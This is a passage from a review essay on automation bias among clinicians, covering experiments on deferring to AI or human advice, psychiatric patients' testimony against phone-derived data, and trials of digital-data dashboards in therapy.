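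Rosbach and colleagues also report an anchoring effect. In their statistical model of pathologists' final estimates, the pathologist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Weights so close to 0.5 can be rational, so they do not prove bias. Pathologists still moved towards the AI when its advice was poor, though less than when it was good, and this is a better sign of a problem.

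### Outcomes that contradict the machine

In these experiments, clinicians could discover that the advice was wrong only by examining the case. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) let physicians see what happened to their patients, which was another way to discover that the software was wrong.

In the first of two online experiments, 105 people who reported working as doctors each treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants saw each patient's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

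The physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients with the high-sensitivity label and 56% of those with the low-sensitivity label. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but their average ratings were 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the high-sensitivity group and 48% of the low-sensitivity group would recover, because more patients in the high-sensitivity group got the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery among the treated patients alone, on average about 27 in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, recovery rates could easily differ by up to 28 points by chance. Each physician's evidence against the labels was therefore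 weaker than Vinas and colleagues suggest. Chance cannot explain the average difference in ratings across 105 physicians, so the labels influenced them, but it is harder to say that any one of them was unreasonable.

In the second experiment, another 118 physicians could give patients a drug that had no effect. Since 70% of patients recovered with or without it, the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the high-sensitivity group and 37% of the low-sensitivity group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. This is more troubling than the first result because overall recovery was the same in both groups, so unequal treatment could not make the labels look correct. The physicians had also seen enough untreated patients recover to have reason to doubt that the drug did much.

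Part of the error may come from the question physicians were asked. A physician who answered with the percentage of treated patients who recovered would have said 70 in both experiments, close to the ratings for the high-sensitivity group. People also tend to credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Neither experiment had a group that saw no labels, so the results do not show how much of the belief in the drug came from the AI. The same labels from a human specialist might have misled physicians as much.

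In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow its labels more closely. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible, because the disease was unfamiliar, nobody had said whether the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

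### Clinicians who did not defer

Other studies have found little automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 evaluations of AI systems and found that the results often conflicted. Even among studies of systems that give the user one recommendation to accept or reject, one found automation bias in experts and another did not. They blame poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context, and too little testing with intended users.

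The survey also notes that experts can often reach a decision from the raw data, for example by choosing a treatment from a patient's results. If so, specialists doing their usual work should be harder to mislead than students or doctors faced with an invented disease. The survey classifies studies and does not measure how much smaller the effect of wrong advice is for these specialists.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes closer to ordinary work because it used a real AI. In 1,300 assessments, ear specialists and residents diagnosed images before and after seeing the AI's output. They then corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct first diagnosis, so deference cannot explain the change. In the other 13, or 1% of all assessments, the clinician gave up a correct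 diagnosis after the AI disagreed.

However, the AI was seldom wrong when the clinician was right, so clinicians had few opportunities to defer to it wrongly. The published counts imply between 32 and 46 such cases, so clinicians switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in roughly 28% to 41% of them. An accurate tool can therefore do little harm overall even if its users catch only some of its errors.

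Physicians sometimes ignore good advice, too. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 did alone. If they had deferred to its answers, their scores would have been much closer to 92%. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues seldom accepted AI suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first judgement.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients that tested whether physicians who received a chatbot's assessment wrote different notes from physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the trial did not plant errors, and comparing notes would not detect copying when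 the assessment matched what the physician would have written anyway.

### Experience and time pressure

Experience seems to reduce deference to machine advice when it helps a clinician check that advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those with less (odds ratio 0.09). The study had only 20 residents, so that figure could be far off, and the researchers call for larger studies. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the most experienced radiologists also did better than the least experienced when the advice was wrong.

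Rosbach and colleagues divided their pathologists into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The weight pathologists gave the AI's advice fell by 0.06 with each step up, so a pathologist in the top band would give it about 0.18 less weight than one in the bottom band. Vinas and colleagues used an invented disease in their experiments, so physicians' medical experience gave them no knowledge of it. The physicians made the same mistakes as members of the public had in an earlier version of the task.

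But relying less on advice is not always better. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the otology professors in the ear study accepted the AI's in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When they rejected it, the professors were correct in 42% of cases, the senior residents in 47%, and the junior residents in only 17% (8 of 48, calculated from the counts). Senior residents rejected advice less often than junior residents and were right far more often when they did. Most rejections were mistakes, even among professors, because the AI was usually right.

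The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues limited pathologists to ten seconds per image for half the images. With the time limit, the average weight they gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase. They switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the limit and 19 of 280 without it.

After these harmful changes, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition and such widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. They also note that time pressure in pathology usually comes from a heavy caseload, which a ten-second countdown may not reproduce. Lyell and colleagues interrupted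 their students during some of the nine cases and gave them longer lists of medicines in others, but neither change made the students significantly more likely to follow wrong alerts.

### How far the results apply to clinics

Advice was wrong much more often in these experiments than a hospital would accept from a tool it had bought.

| Experiment | How much of the advice was wrong | What participants could check it against |
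|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Alerts for 3 of the 6 patients who had them | A drug reference |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | The mammogram |
| The Pakistani trial | Recommendations for 3 of 6 vignettes, in one group | The vignette and conventional resources |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors in about half of the images | The tissue image |
| Vinas and colleagues | Every distinction between high and low sensitivity | The recovery of 60 patients |

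A high error rate lets researchers observe many responses to wrong advice in a short session, but it makes a tool look more harmful than it would be in use. The antidepressant experiment allows a rough correction. If p is the share of recommendations that are correct, the tool does neither good nor harm on average when

0.384p + 0.299(1 − p) = 0.357

which gives a p of about 0.68. The tool would improve clinicians' choices if it were right in more than about two thirds of cases. The same calculation for Lyell and colleagues' students, counting missed mistakes and wrongly withheld medicines equally, also gives about two thirds.

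On these figures, a tool that is right 90% of the time would help in both settings. But the calculation assumes that people would treat it as they treated the tools in the experiments, and they might well check it less because its errors would be rare. Participants who see several absurd recommendations in one sitting may also become suspicious, so experiments could understate how often clinicians follow a single wrong one in practice. Equally frequent errors can also differ greatly in harm, since a missed drug interaction can kill a patient, while an unnecessary alert may only lead to a phone call.

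Invented errors may also differ from the ones that software makes. Researchers usually need errors that are clearly wrong so that they can mark the clinician's answer. Real errors can be subtler, such as a relapse flag based on a week of incomplete phone data, and clinicians may miss more of them. Real tools can also make errors so odd that any clinician would notice. The pathology and ear studies avoided this problem by using working software, but the researchers could not choose which errors it made.

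Most participants had no patient to examine. A vignette gives all the facts in advance, so a physician who doubts a recommendation can only reread the page. The psychiatrist can ask her patient about the ten days at home and learn about the ankle, so an experiment without that option may overstate how much she depends on the flag. *Do as AI say*, an online experiment with eight cases, acknowledges that it could not recreate the discussions physicians have about their patients.

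*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in a setting closer to a ward. Physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They reviewed each patient's data, examined a mannequin, and told an experimenter playing the nurse which fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give over the next hour. An AI gave recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. When the researchers piloted the cases, other doctors agreed with their ratings of safe and unsafe 93% of the time, so a careful physician should have been able to recognise most of the unsafe recommendations. However, the mannequin could not answer questions about the patient's history, such as why the patient had stayed at home.

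Mistakes in an experiment also have no consequences. *Do as AI say* warns that a web-based tool has a limited ability to capture the risk in a clinical decision. Participants who cannot hurt anyone may check advice less carefully, which would make deference look more common than it is in practice. But they also do not have to explain to a patient's family, or a court, why they overrode a recommendation that turned out to be right. If Ryan and colleagues are correct about liability, fear of having to do so could make clinicians follow recommendations more often in practice than in experiments.

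Clinicians who see only six or eight cases also have little time to learn where a tool fails. A psychiatrist who has used relapse flags for a year may know that they often go off when a patient is injured or changes phone, and may ask about both before she considers changing the dose. Or she may have stopped checking because the flags have usually been right.

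## Whether clinicians believe a machine more than a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object that the harm researchers attribute to automation bias resembles the harm of any wrong information, including a colleague's. A psychiatrist who raises a patient's dose because of a wrong amber flag might have done the same if a colleague had wrongly told her that the patient was relapsing. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered physicians' scores, but no group received the same errors from a senior doctor, so the trial cannot show that a machine misled physicians more than a person would have.

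Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu offer a framework for choosing between deferring to a tool, scrutinising its output and collaborating with it. The choice depends on how accurate the tool is compared with the clinician, and on whether the two make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician and the tool were both wrong in only 5, so perfect collaboration could get 95 right. If she had also been wrong in all 15 cases the tool got wrong, she could not have corrected any of its errors, and could have done no better than defer to it and get 85 right.

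The framework is hard to apply in a clinic. A psychiatrist can look up the accuracy of a relapse alarm, but she rarely knows how often she misses relapses herself, or whether she and the software miss the same ones. Collaboration also requires her to recognise which of them is right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

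*Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a related article in which Rodman and Zwaan propose asking whether a clinician and an AI together reason better than a clinician alone. The clinician in the example passes that test, although she abandoned six right answers.

Researchers could test this objection with the same experiment that would distinguish automation bias from anchoring, in which they attribute identical content to software for some clinicians and to a person for others. If wrong content misleads both groups equally, clinicians trust advice too much in general. Software could still do more harm than a mistaken colleague, because a faulty program can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

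### The same words in a tweet and a clinic note

Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, which Palo Alto University summarises, on evaluations of criminal responsibility. In these evaluations, an expert advises a court on whether a defendant's mental illness excuses a crime. One experiment tested laypeople and the other tested practising forensic clinicians. Participants read a defendant's statements as a Twitter post, as part of a clinic note, or as an excerpt from another examiner's forensic report. The researchers also varied whether the statements suggested psychosis.

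Both groups were more sceptical of the tweet than of the other two sources, particularly when its content suggested a mental illness. They still considered it potentially useful. Batastini and colleagues point out that all three sources relied on the defendant's own statements, so the clinic note contained no independent evidence that the statements were true.

Some of the extra trust in the note may be reasonable. A clinician who records a patient's words knows who said them and when, and has seen how the patient behaved, whereas anyone with the password could have written the tweet. But Batastini and colleagues suggest that a spontaneous post could sometimes be more accurate than a rehearsed conversation with a professional. The experiments recorded first impressions and did not establish why participants were sceptical.

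The experiments show how people judge raw tweets, which are written by a person and not interpreted by software, so they test the material for a social media indicator and not the indicator itself. If software turned the same tweet into "language consistent with psychosis: high", the clinician would no longer see the joke or song lyric that might have made her doubt it. She might trust the label more than the tweet, or she might distrust both.

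### The same X-ray advice from an AI or a radiologist

*Do as AI say* (2021) tested responses to computer advice more directly, although human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, a group with less expertise in reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

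Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when they thought an AI had written it, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly by source. The radiologists' response is an example of algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over equally good advice from a machine. The opposite preference is called algorithm appreciation. Although the stated source affected radiologists' ratings, it did not significantly affect how many diagnoses either group got right. Inaccurate advice misled physicians whether they believed it came from a machine or a person, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect.

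However, the experiment was not precise enough to show that the label made no difference. The published standard errors are compatible with one label having roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis, for example if half of the physicians were right under one label and two thirds under the other.

About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice. The experiment had no unaided group to show how many would have been wrong without the advice. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians did not give a wrong diagnosis in either case. Individuals therefore differed widely, but no characteristic the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

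The experiment also made human advice more like software. Physicians normally look at a case before asking a colleague, and they can then argue with the answer. In the experiment, the supposed radiologist's advice arrived with the X-ray, as an automated reading would, and the physicians couldn't question it. In practice, a machine might mislead physicians more than a colleague does simply because its advice comes first.

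Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, ran a similar experiment in which all the advice was correct. They analysed the diagnoses that 222 physicians made in six cases. On X-rays without annotations marking the abnormality, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. On annotated X-rays, they were only about 1.2 times as high, though the difference between annotated and unannotated X-rays could be due to chance.

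That result suggests that physicians followed advice more readily when it was labelled as AI, which could be dangerous if the advice were wrong. But physicians in the 2021 experiment did see wrong advice, and there was no clear difference between the labels. When Gaube and colleagues analysed radiologists and the other physicians separately, the label's effect was also not significant in either group. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice more highly, but the analysis showed no significant difference in ratings. Radiologists did report being more confident in their diagnoses with the AI label, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

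Experiments with members of the public have produced similarly mixed results. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as slightly less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) when the researchers attributed it to an AI. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), randomly assigned labels generally had little effect on ratings, though the label "doctor" made accurate AI answers, but not inaccurate ones, seem more trustworthy. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the claimed source explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% in whether they thought someone should take it. As with the radiologists, the source seems to have affected opinions of the advice more than willingness to use it.

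### Psychiatrists and family doctors

Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, asked 83 Canadian psychiatrists, more than half of them residents, to review a fictional patient with depression. For each of four visits, they read the full clinical note, then a dashboard with a short summary of it and a treatment recommendation. Half the psychiatrists believed an AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and the others believed the patient's treating psychiatrist had written them. Two of the four summaries left out important information, and two of the recommendations contradicted clinical guidelines, including one to lower the dose of a medication that was working.

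On a scale from 1 to 5, the psychiatrists rated the summaries 3.07 on average when they thought an AI had written them and 3.48 when they thought a psychiatrist had. Correct recommendations averaged 3.13 with the AI label and 3.61 with the human one. Incorrect recommendations averaged 1.75 and 1.86, which did not differ significantly. The psychiatrists seem to have recognised bad advice whichever label it carried, at least when they had the full note.

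They rated bad summaries less harshly, giving them 2.95 on average, compared with 3.60 for good ones. One of the bad summaries omitted the patient's side effects and significant stresses in her life. A psychiatrist who had read only that summary could not have noticed the omission.

Clinicians may have preferred the human work because it came from the patient's own psychiatrist, who would know things about her that no note contained, and not because they distrusted machines. Maslej and colleagues also recorded ratings rather than treatment decisions, and the two can differ. In the antidepressant experiment described earlier, clinicians rated wrong recommendations as slightly less useful but still made worse choices after seeing them. The radiologists who thought less of advice labelled as AI were also no better at resisting it.

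In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated psychological advice without being told whether an AI or an expert had written it. They could not tell which was which, but 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This could be prejudice against AI, or they may have assumed that an expert wrote the advice they already liked. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so the result fits either explanation.

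*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes an experiment measuring how much AI predictions changed physicians' decisions. The experiment gave 372 Danish primary care physicians vignettes of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians made a diagnostic and treatment decision, saw a diagnostic signal and decided again. The signal was equally accurate for everyone, but it was presented to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as a dipstick urine test result.

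The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to an equally accurate dipstick test. If a positive dipstick raised a physician's estimate of the chance of infection from 40% to 70%, the equivalent AI prediction would raise it only to about 58%. About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. The physicians seem to have relied too little on the AI compared with the dipstick, but unfamiliarity may explain much of the difference. They had used dipsticks for years, while *AI adoption in primary care* (2025), the study's registration, describes the AI tools as hypothetical. The experiment also does not directly test the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because neither source was a person.

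Huang and colleagues found that physicians gave the AI signal less weight on average than the dipstick, but two errors led to more antibiotic prescribing with the AI signal. Physicians who used the AI treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, although they were not. When they saw the AI alongside another signal that added nothing new, they also counted both as evidence, as a psychiatrist might with a risk score and the chart it was based on.

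The scoping review found that clinicians' attitudes towards AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. This can be reconciled with the radiologists' behaviour in *Do as AI say* because the two findings concern different comparisons. Doctors who trust AI may follow its advice more than sceptical colleagues do, even if doctors on average follow it no more than advice from a person.

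What clinicians think "AI" means probably matters too. Vinas and colleagues suspect that most of their physicians assumed the fictional AI had already passed tests. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, physicians received equally accurate signals and still discounted the AI. Experience could change either attitude. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), which tests AI agents rather than clinicians, cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. A psychiatrist might therefore be quicker to dismiss software that has raised five false alarms than a colleague who has been wrong five times.

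These experiments give little evidence that clinicians generally believe a machine more than another professional. They support the objection that wrong advice is harmful whoever gives it, but only the 2021 X-ray experiment tested how wrong advice from each source affected clinicians' decisions.

### When a patient denies what the phone suggests

In psychiatry, the person who contradicts a machine is often the patient, and clinicians may trust patients much less than they trust colleagues. Slack and Barclay argue that digital phenotyping will make this worse. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against a group the speaker belongs to. It is a form of epistemic injustice, the wronging of people as sources of knowledge.

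The argument begins with the claim that clinicians already discount what psychiatric patients tell them. Slack and Barclay describe a young man on a ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist took this for a delusion, but it was true. They also cite studies in which patients said staff had ignored their complaints about side effects, and in which nurses described colleagues treating physical complaints as signs of mental illness. A past diagnosis can affect how clinicians later interpret a person's behaviour. One man with a history of psychosis was detained partly because staff considered him "excessively polite".

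Slack and Barclay argue that medicine favours data that seem objective. Psychiatry has no blood test for depression, so clinicians may welcome a phone's record as an objective measure. Neither the patient nor the psychiatrist can usually examine how the software reached its conclusion. If the patient disputes the conclusion, the psychiatrist may take her denial as a sign of poor insight, and therefore as further evidence that the software is right. Slack and Barclay fear that this could lead to a wrong diagnosis or unjustified detention.

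Slack and Barclay accept that delusions can legitimately reduce a patient's credibility. The earlier relapse alarm example shows how much weight a patient's denial might deserve. After an alarm, the chance of relapse was 16%. Suppose that, when asked, 98% of well patients and 60% of relapsing patients say they are well. If denials and alarms are independent within each group, a denial lowers the chance of relapse from 16% to about 10%. The change is modest, but a psychiatrist who ignored the denial would overestimate the risk by more than half.

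The patient's denial should almost never raise the psychiatrist's estimate of relapse. It could do so only if relapsing patients denied relapse more often than well patients, and nearly all well patients deny it. Even if every relapsing patient denied it, the chance of relapse would stay at about 16%. Treating a bare denial as a symptom is therefore a mistake, although what else the patient says may be informative. If she says that spies have replaced her phone, the psychiatrist has reason to worry, but if she says that she sprained her ankle, the psychiatrist can examine it.

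Slack and Barclay also describe the opposite case, in which a patient reports illness in an emergency department and staff turn her away because an algorithm rates her risk as low. A clinician who always believed whichever source suggested illness would avoid this mistake, but would also never accept a well patient's denial when a machine indicated illness.

Slack and Barclay also consider who decides what the software measures. Some people who hear voices find the experience meaningful or comforting, but a tool built around psychiatric symptoms may count any such experience as a sign of illness. They cite a review of 132 studies of algorithmic and data-driven technology in mental health care, only four of which substantially involved people with lived experience of mental illness. They think phone data could also benefit patients, for example by supporting a patient's claim that a drug is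 not working or challenging a clinician's assumptions about her. In their view, a result should at most prompt a conversation with the patient and should never justify detention or involuntary treatment on its own.

### Testing the argument

The evidence that clinicians discount psychiatric patients' testimony comes mainly from interviews and individual cases, which show that clinicians sometimes wrongly disbelieve patients, but not how often, or whether phone data would make them do it more. Batastini and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support, because people trusted the same words more when a professional had recorded them, especially if the words suggested mental illness. But those participants doubted statements that made a defendant seem ill, whereas Slack and Barclay are concerned about clinicians who doubt a patient when she says she is well. A defendant may gain from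 seeming ill, while a patient who fears admission may gain from seeming well, so scepticism in one setting may not carry over to the other.

Some experiments count against the claim that clinicians see machine data as objective. In a study by Maslej and colleagues, psychiatrists preferred another psychiatrist's work to an AI's, and the radiologists in *Do as AI say* rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI. If clinicians generally believed machines were superior, these experiments should have shown it. But none of them compared software with a patient, and a psychiatrist could trust software less than a colleague but more than a patient.

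How a display presents the data may also matter. The physicians in Huang and colleagues' study gave more weight to a dipstick than to an equally accurate AI prediction. A dashboard that reads "at home for ten days" may look more like a test result than one that reads "AI predicts relapse", even if both are based on the same phone data. Psychiatrists might accept the first statement as fact and then infer a relapse themselves. Slack and Barclay's concern about apparently objective data could therefore be right even if clinicians are suspicious of anything called AI.

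The closest evidence from practice that Slack and Barclay cite is research on databases that track patients' prescriptions. It found that prescribers gave more weight to information from these databases than to patients' own accounts. This supports their argument, but a pharmacy's record of dispensing a drug is usually firmer evidence than a relapse prediction. Doctors who prescribe addictive drugs also have a particular reason to expect some patients to mislead them. The finding therefore does not establish how psychiatrists would treat a disputed estimate of mood.

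Researchers still need direct evidence on how clinicians weigh a patient's denial against a machine indicator that contradicts it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) considers what should happen when a clinician and an AI disagree. But when the patient and the AI disagree, the clinician has to judge between them and may not yet have an opinion of her own.

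Researchers could give psychiatrists a vignette in which a patient says she is well and has stayed at home because of an injury. One group would read only this account. The others would also read a statement that her recent behaviour suggests a relapse, attributed at random to phone software, the patient's sister or a community nurse. They would be told that each source had been equally accurate in the past. Comparing these psychiatrists with the first group would show how much the statement changed their decisions. If they disbelieved the patient more often when the statement was attributed to software, this would be evidence that they favoured the software for reasons other than its accuracy.

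To test for prejudice, the researchers would also need to vary the patient's history. Some psychiatrists could read about a woman with previous psychosis and others about a woman with previous heart failure, with the disputed statement changed to suit her illness. Since psychosis can affect insight, a difference between the two groups would not alone prove prejudice. The researchers would have to tell the psychiatrists how often patients with each history had given accurate accounts, then check whether they discounted the woman with psychosis more than those figures justified. The patient should also be right in some vignettes and the software in others.

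Such a study would need about 360 psychiatrists in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who disbelieve the patient, if each psychiatrist judged one vignette. Maslej and colleagues had 83 psychiatrists in total.

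## Trials and interviews on patients' phone and social media data

Two American trials tested whether it was useful to give clinicians summaries of data from their own patients' phones and online accounts. These trials are the closest researchers have come to testing the psychiatrist's dashboard in ordinary care. The patients agreed to share their data, and the researchers chose at random whose clinicians would receive a summary. The trials could not show whether clinicians trusted the summaries too much.

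### What the dashboards contained

For *Dashboard Intervention for Tracking Digital Social Media Activity in the Clinical Care*, Miller, Lhaksampa and colleagues (2025) recruited patients aged 12 or over who were being treated for a mood or anxiety disorder at Johns Hopkins or an affiliated institute. The patients installed Bark, a commercial app that parents use to monitor their children's messages and browsing. The researchers turned off its alerts and used it only to collect text from the accounts patients chose to share.

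Before each appointment, the clinician received a dashboard showing how many messages the patient had sent and received in the past week, when, and on which platforms. It listed the main themes of the messages and showed trends in the patient's use of pronouns, which may be related to mental health. It also included sample messages, which stayed masked until the patient gave permission to read them during the appointment.

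*Effect of Integrating Patient-Generated Digital Data Into Mental Health Therapy* (Merchant, Southwick and colleagues, 2023) reports a University of Pennsylvania study of 115 adults treated by 69 therapists. The study's dashboard showed how long the patient had used the phone between midnight and 4 a.m., how far the patient had walked, and the five most common words in the patient's Facebook posts and online searches. Over 60 days, the researchers sent 352 dashboards for the 57 patients in the dashboard group, about six each, and reminded patients and therapists to look at them together.

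Neither dashboard gave a diagnosis or a risk of relapse. A therapist who saw two hours of phone use at 3 a.m. had to interpret it herself, and she could draw the wrong conclusion about the patient even if the phone had recorded the use accurately. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how clinicians respond when software draws the conclusion for them, as with the amber flag.

### Effects on patients

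Miller and colleagues randomised 97 patients and analysed 86. Over three months, depression scores averaged 8.67 in the dashboard group and 9.56 in the usual-care group, on a scale from 0 to 27 where higher scores are worse. The adjusted difference of 0.83 points in favour of the dashboard was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 points better to about 1.5 points worse, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit or a small harm.

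Merchant and colleagues measured quality of life on a scale from 0 to 100. After 60 days, it had fallen by 0.39 points in the dashboard group and 1.98 points in the other group. The difference of 1.60 points (95% confidence interval -3.67 to 6.86) was not significant either, and neither were the differences in depression, anxiety and the relationship between patient and therapist.

Both trials took place largely during the COVID-19 pandemic, when much care moved online. Vahia, Sava and colleagues (2023) point out in *Digital Collateral Information Through Electronic and Social Media in Psychotherapy* that therapists may have received less clinical information in virtual sessions than in person. Extra information should have been particularly useful then, so the lack of a clear benefit is a little more discouraging than it first appears.

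The patients who might have gained most may also have stayed away. Miller and colleagues found that worries about privacy slowed recruitment, and participants could leave out any account they liked. A patient who wanted to hide a relapse could have shared her email but withheld the account where she wrote about it.

### How the trials measured clinicians' use of the data

Both teams asked clinicians to complete the McLean Collateral Information and Clinical Actionability Scale after each session. Owoyemi, Salcone and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Quantifying Collateral Information in Psychiatry*, describe how they developed it at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts. The clinician first ticks the sources of collateral information she reviewed, such as medical records, laboratory results, a conversation with a relative or the patient's digital information. For each source, she notes whether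 it added anything about the patient's history, functioning or circumstances. She then ticks the actions she took, such as changing a medication or making a referral, and records whether she discussed the alternatives, risks and benefits with the patient. Adding up the ticks gives one score for sources and another for actions.

The scale has no item for whether a source was right or whether an action was a good idea. If the psychiatrist sees the amber flag and raises the dose, she ticks "digital information" and a change of medication, and her scores are the same whether the patient was relapsing or had sprained an ankle.

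The scale may be imprecise even as a count. Owoyemi and colleagues tested it with seven clinicians in 89 sessions, and two researchers also completed it using only the clinicians' notes. The researchers agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their counts of sources correlated at only about 0.25 with the clinicians' counts, and the correlation for actions was not significant. The clinicians may have misremembered what they had done or left it out of their notes. Either way, a trial that relies on this scale may miss small changes in what clinicians do.

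Clinicians in the same test who reviewed more sources also took slightly more actions. Owoyemi and colleagues see this as an early signal that more varied collateral information may improve care. But a clinician may both call the family and change the treatment because a patient is getting worse, so the numbers of sources and actions could rise together even if the call made no difference.

In the Johns Hopkins trial, clinicians discussed digital activity at significantly more visits in the dashboard group than in the other group, with averages of 1.07 and 0.18 visits per patient. Patients in the dashboard group had about eight visits each, so clinicians discussed it with them at only about one visit in eight. Clinicians did not change treatment at significantly more visits in the dashboard group than in the other group.

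That result is mildly reassuring, because treatment changes should have become more common if clinicians had often raised doses in response to a worrying message count. But errors in opposite directions could leave the total number of changes the same. One clinician might change a treatment that was working because the patient had stopped texting friends, while another might continue a failing treatment because the patient's messages looked normal.

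The Pennsylvania result is odder because therapists previewed all 352 dashboards, yet the number of collateral sources they reported reviewing per session did not differ significantly between the dashboard group (an average of 1.20) and the other group (1.04). If they had counted the dashboard as an extra source every time, the average should have risen by about one. They may have looked at the dashboard beforehand and then not used it in the session. Or they may have used it in place of another source, such as a call to a relative, which would be closer to automation bias. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

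### What a trial of over-trust would need

Neither team checked whether the dashboards described the patients accurately, and neither deliberately added errors to them, so the trials cannot detect over-trust.

| | The two dashboard trials | A trial that could detect over-trust |
|---|---|---|
| What the dashboard states | Counts, times, distances and common words | Something specific that researchers can check, such as "slept less than usual this week" |
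| Clinician's judgement | Not recorded before the clinician saw the dashboard | Recorded before and after she sees it |
| Patient's true state | Questionnaires, which nobody compared with the dashboard | A separate measurement or an interview by someone who has not seen the dashboard |
| Wrong statements | Unknown number | Known number, found by checking or planted in simulated consultations |
| Use of the dashboard | Reports by clinicians after the session | A log of what the clinician opened and a recording of what she asked |

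Planting errors in a real patient's dashboard could do harm, so researchers would have to use actors playing patients. In real care, they could study errors that occur anyway, for example when a patient leaves her phone at a friend's flat. To find these errors, they would need a second source of information independent of the phone. A bedside sleep monitor could check a statement about sleep. For a statement about mood, an independent interviewer could speak to the patient and a relative, although both might be mistaken or hold something back.

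Recording the consultation would help reveal omission errors by showing which questions the clinician skipped when the dashboard looked normal. As in other studies of advice, some clinicians should also give their judgement twice without seeing a dashboard.

Such a trial would also need clinicians to use the dashboard much more. In the Johns Hopkins trial, clinicians discussed digital activity at about 48 visits in the whole dashboard group. If the dashboard was misleading at a fifth of these visits, and clinicians would have judged the patient correctly without it at four fifths of those, there were about eight occasions on which a clinician could have abandoned a correct judgement. If clinicians did so on two of the eight, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

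Estimating a rate of about 25% to within 10 percentage points would require about 72 such occasions, drawn from 450 visits at which clinicians used the dashboard. At the rate of use in the Johns Hopkins trial, researchers would need about 420 patients with dashboards. If clinicians used the dashboard at every visit, about 55 patients would be enough. The real numbers would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Still, persuading clinicians to open the dashboard would take less effort than recruiting hundreds of extra patients.

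### What clinicians say they do with digital data

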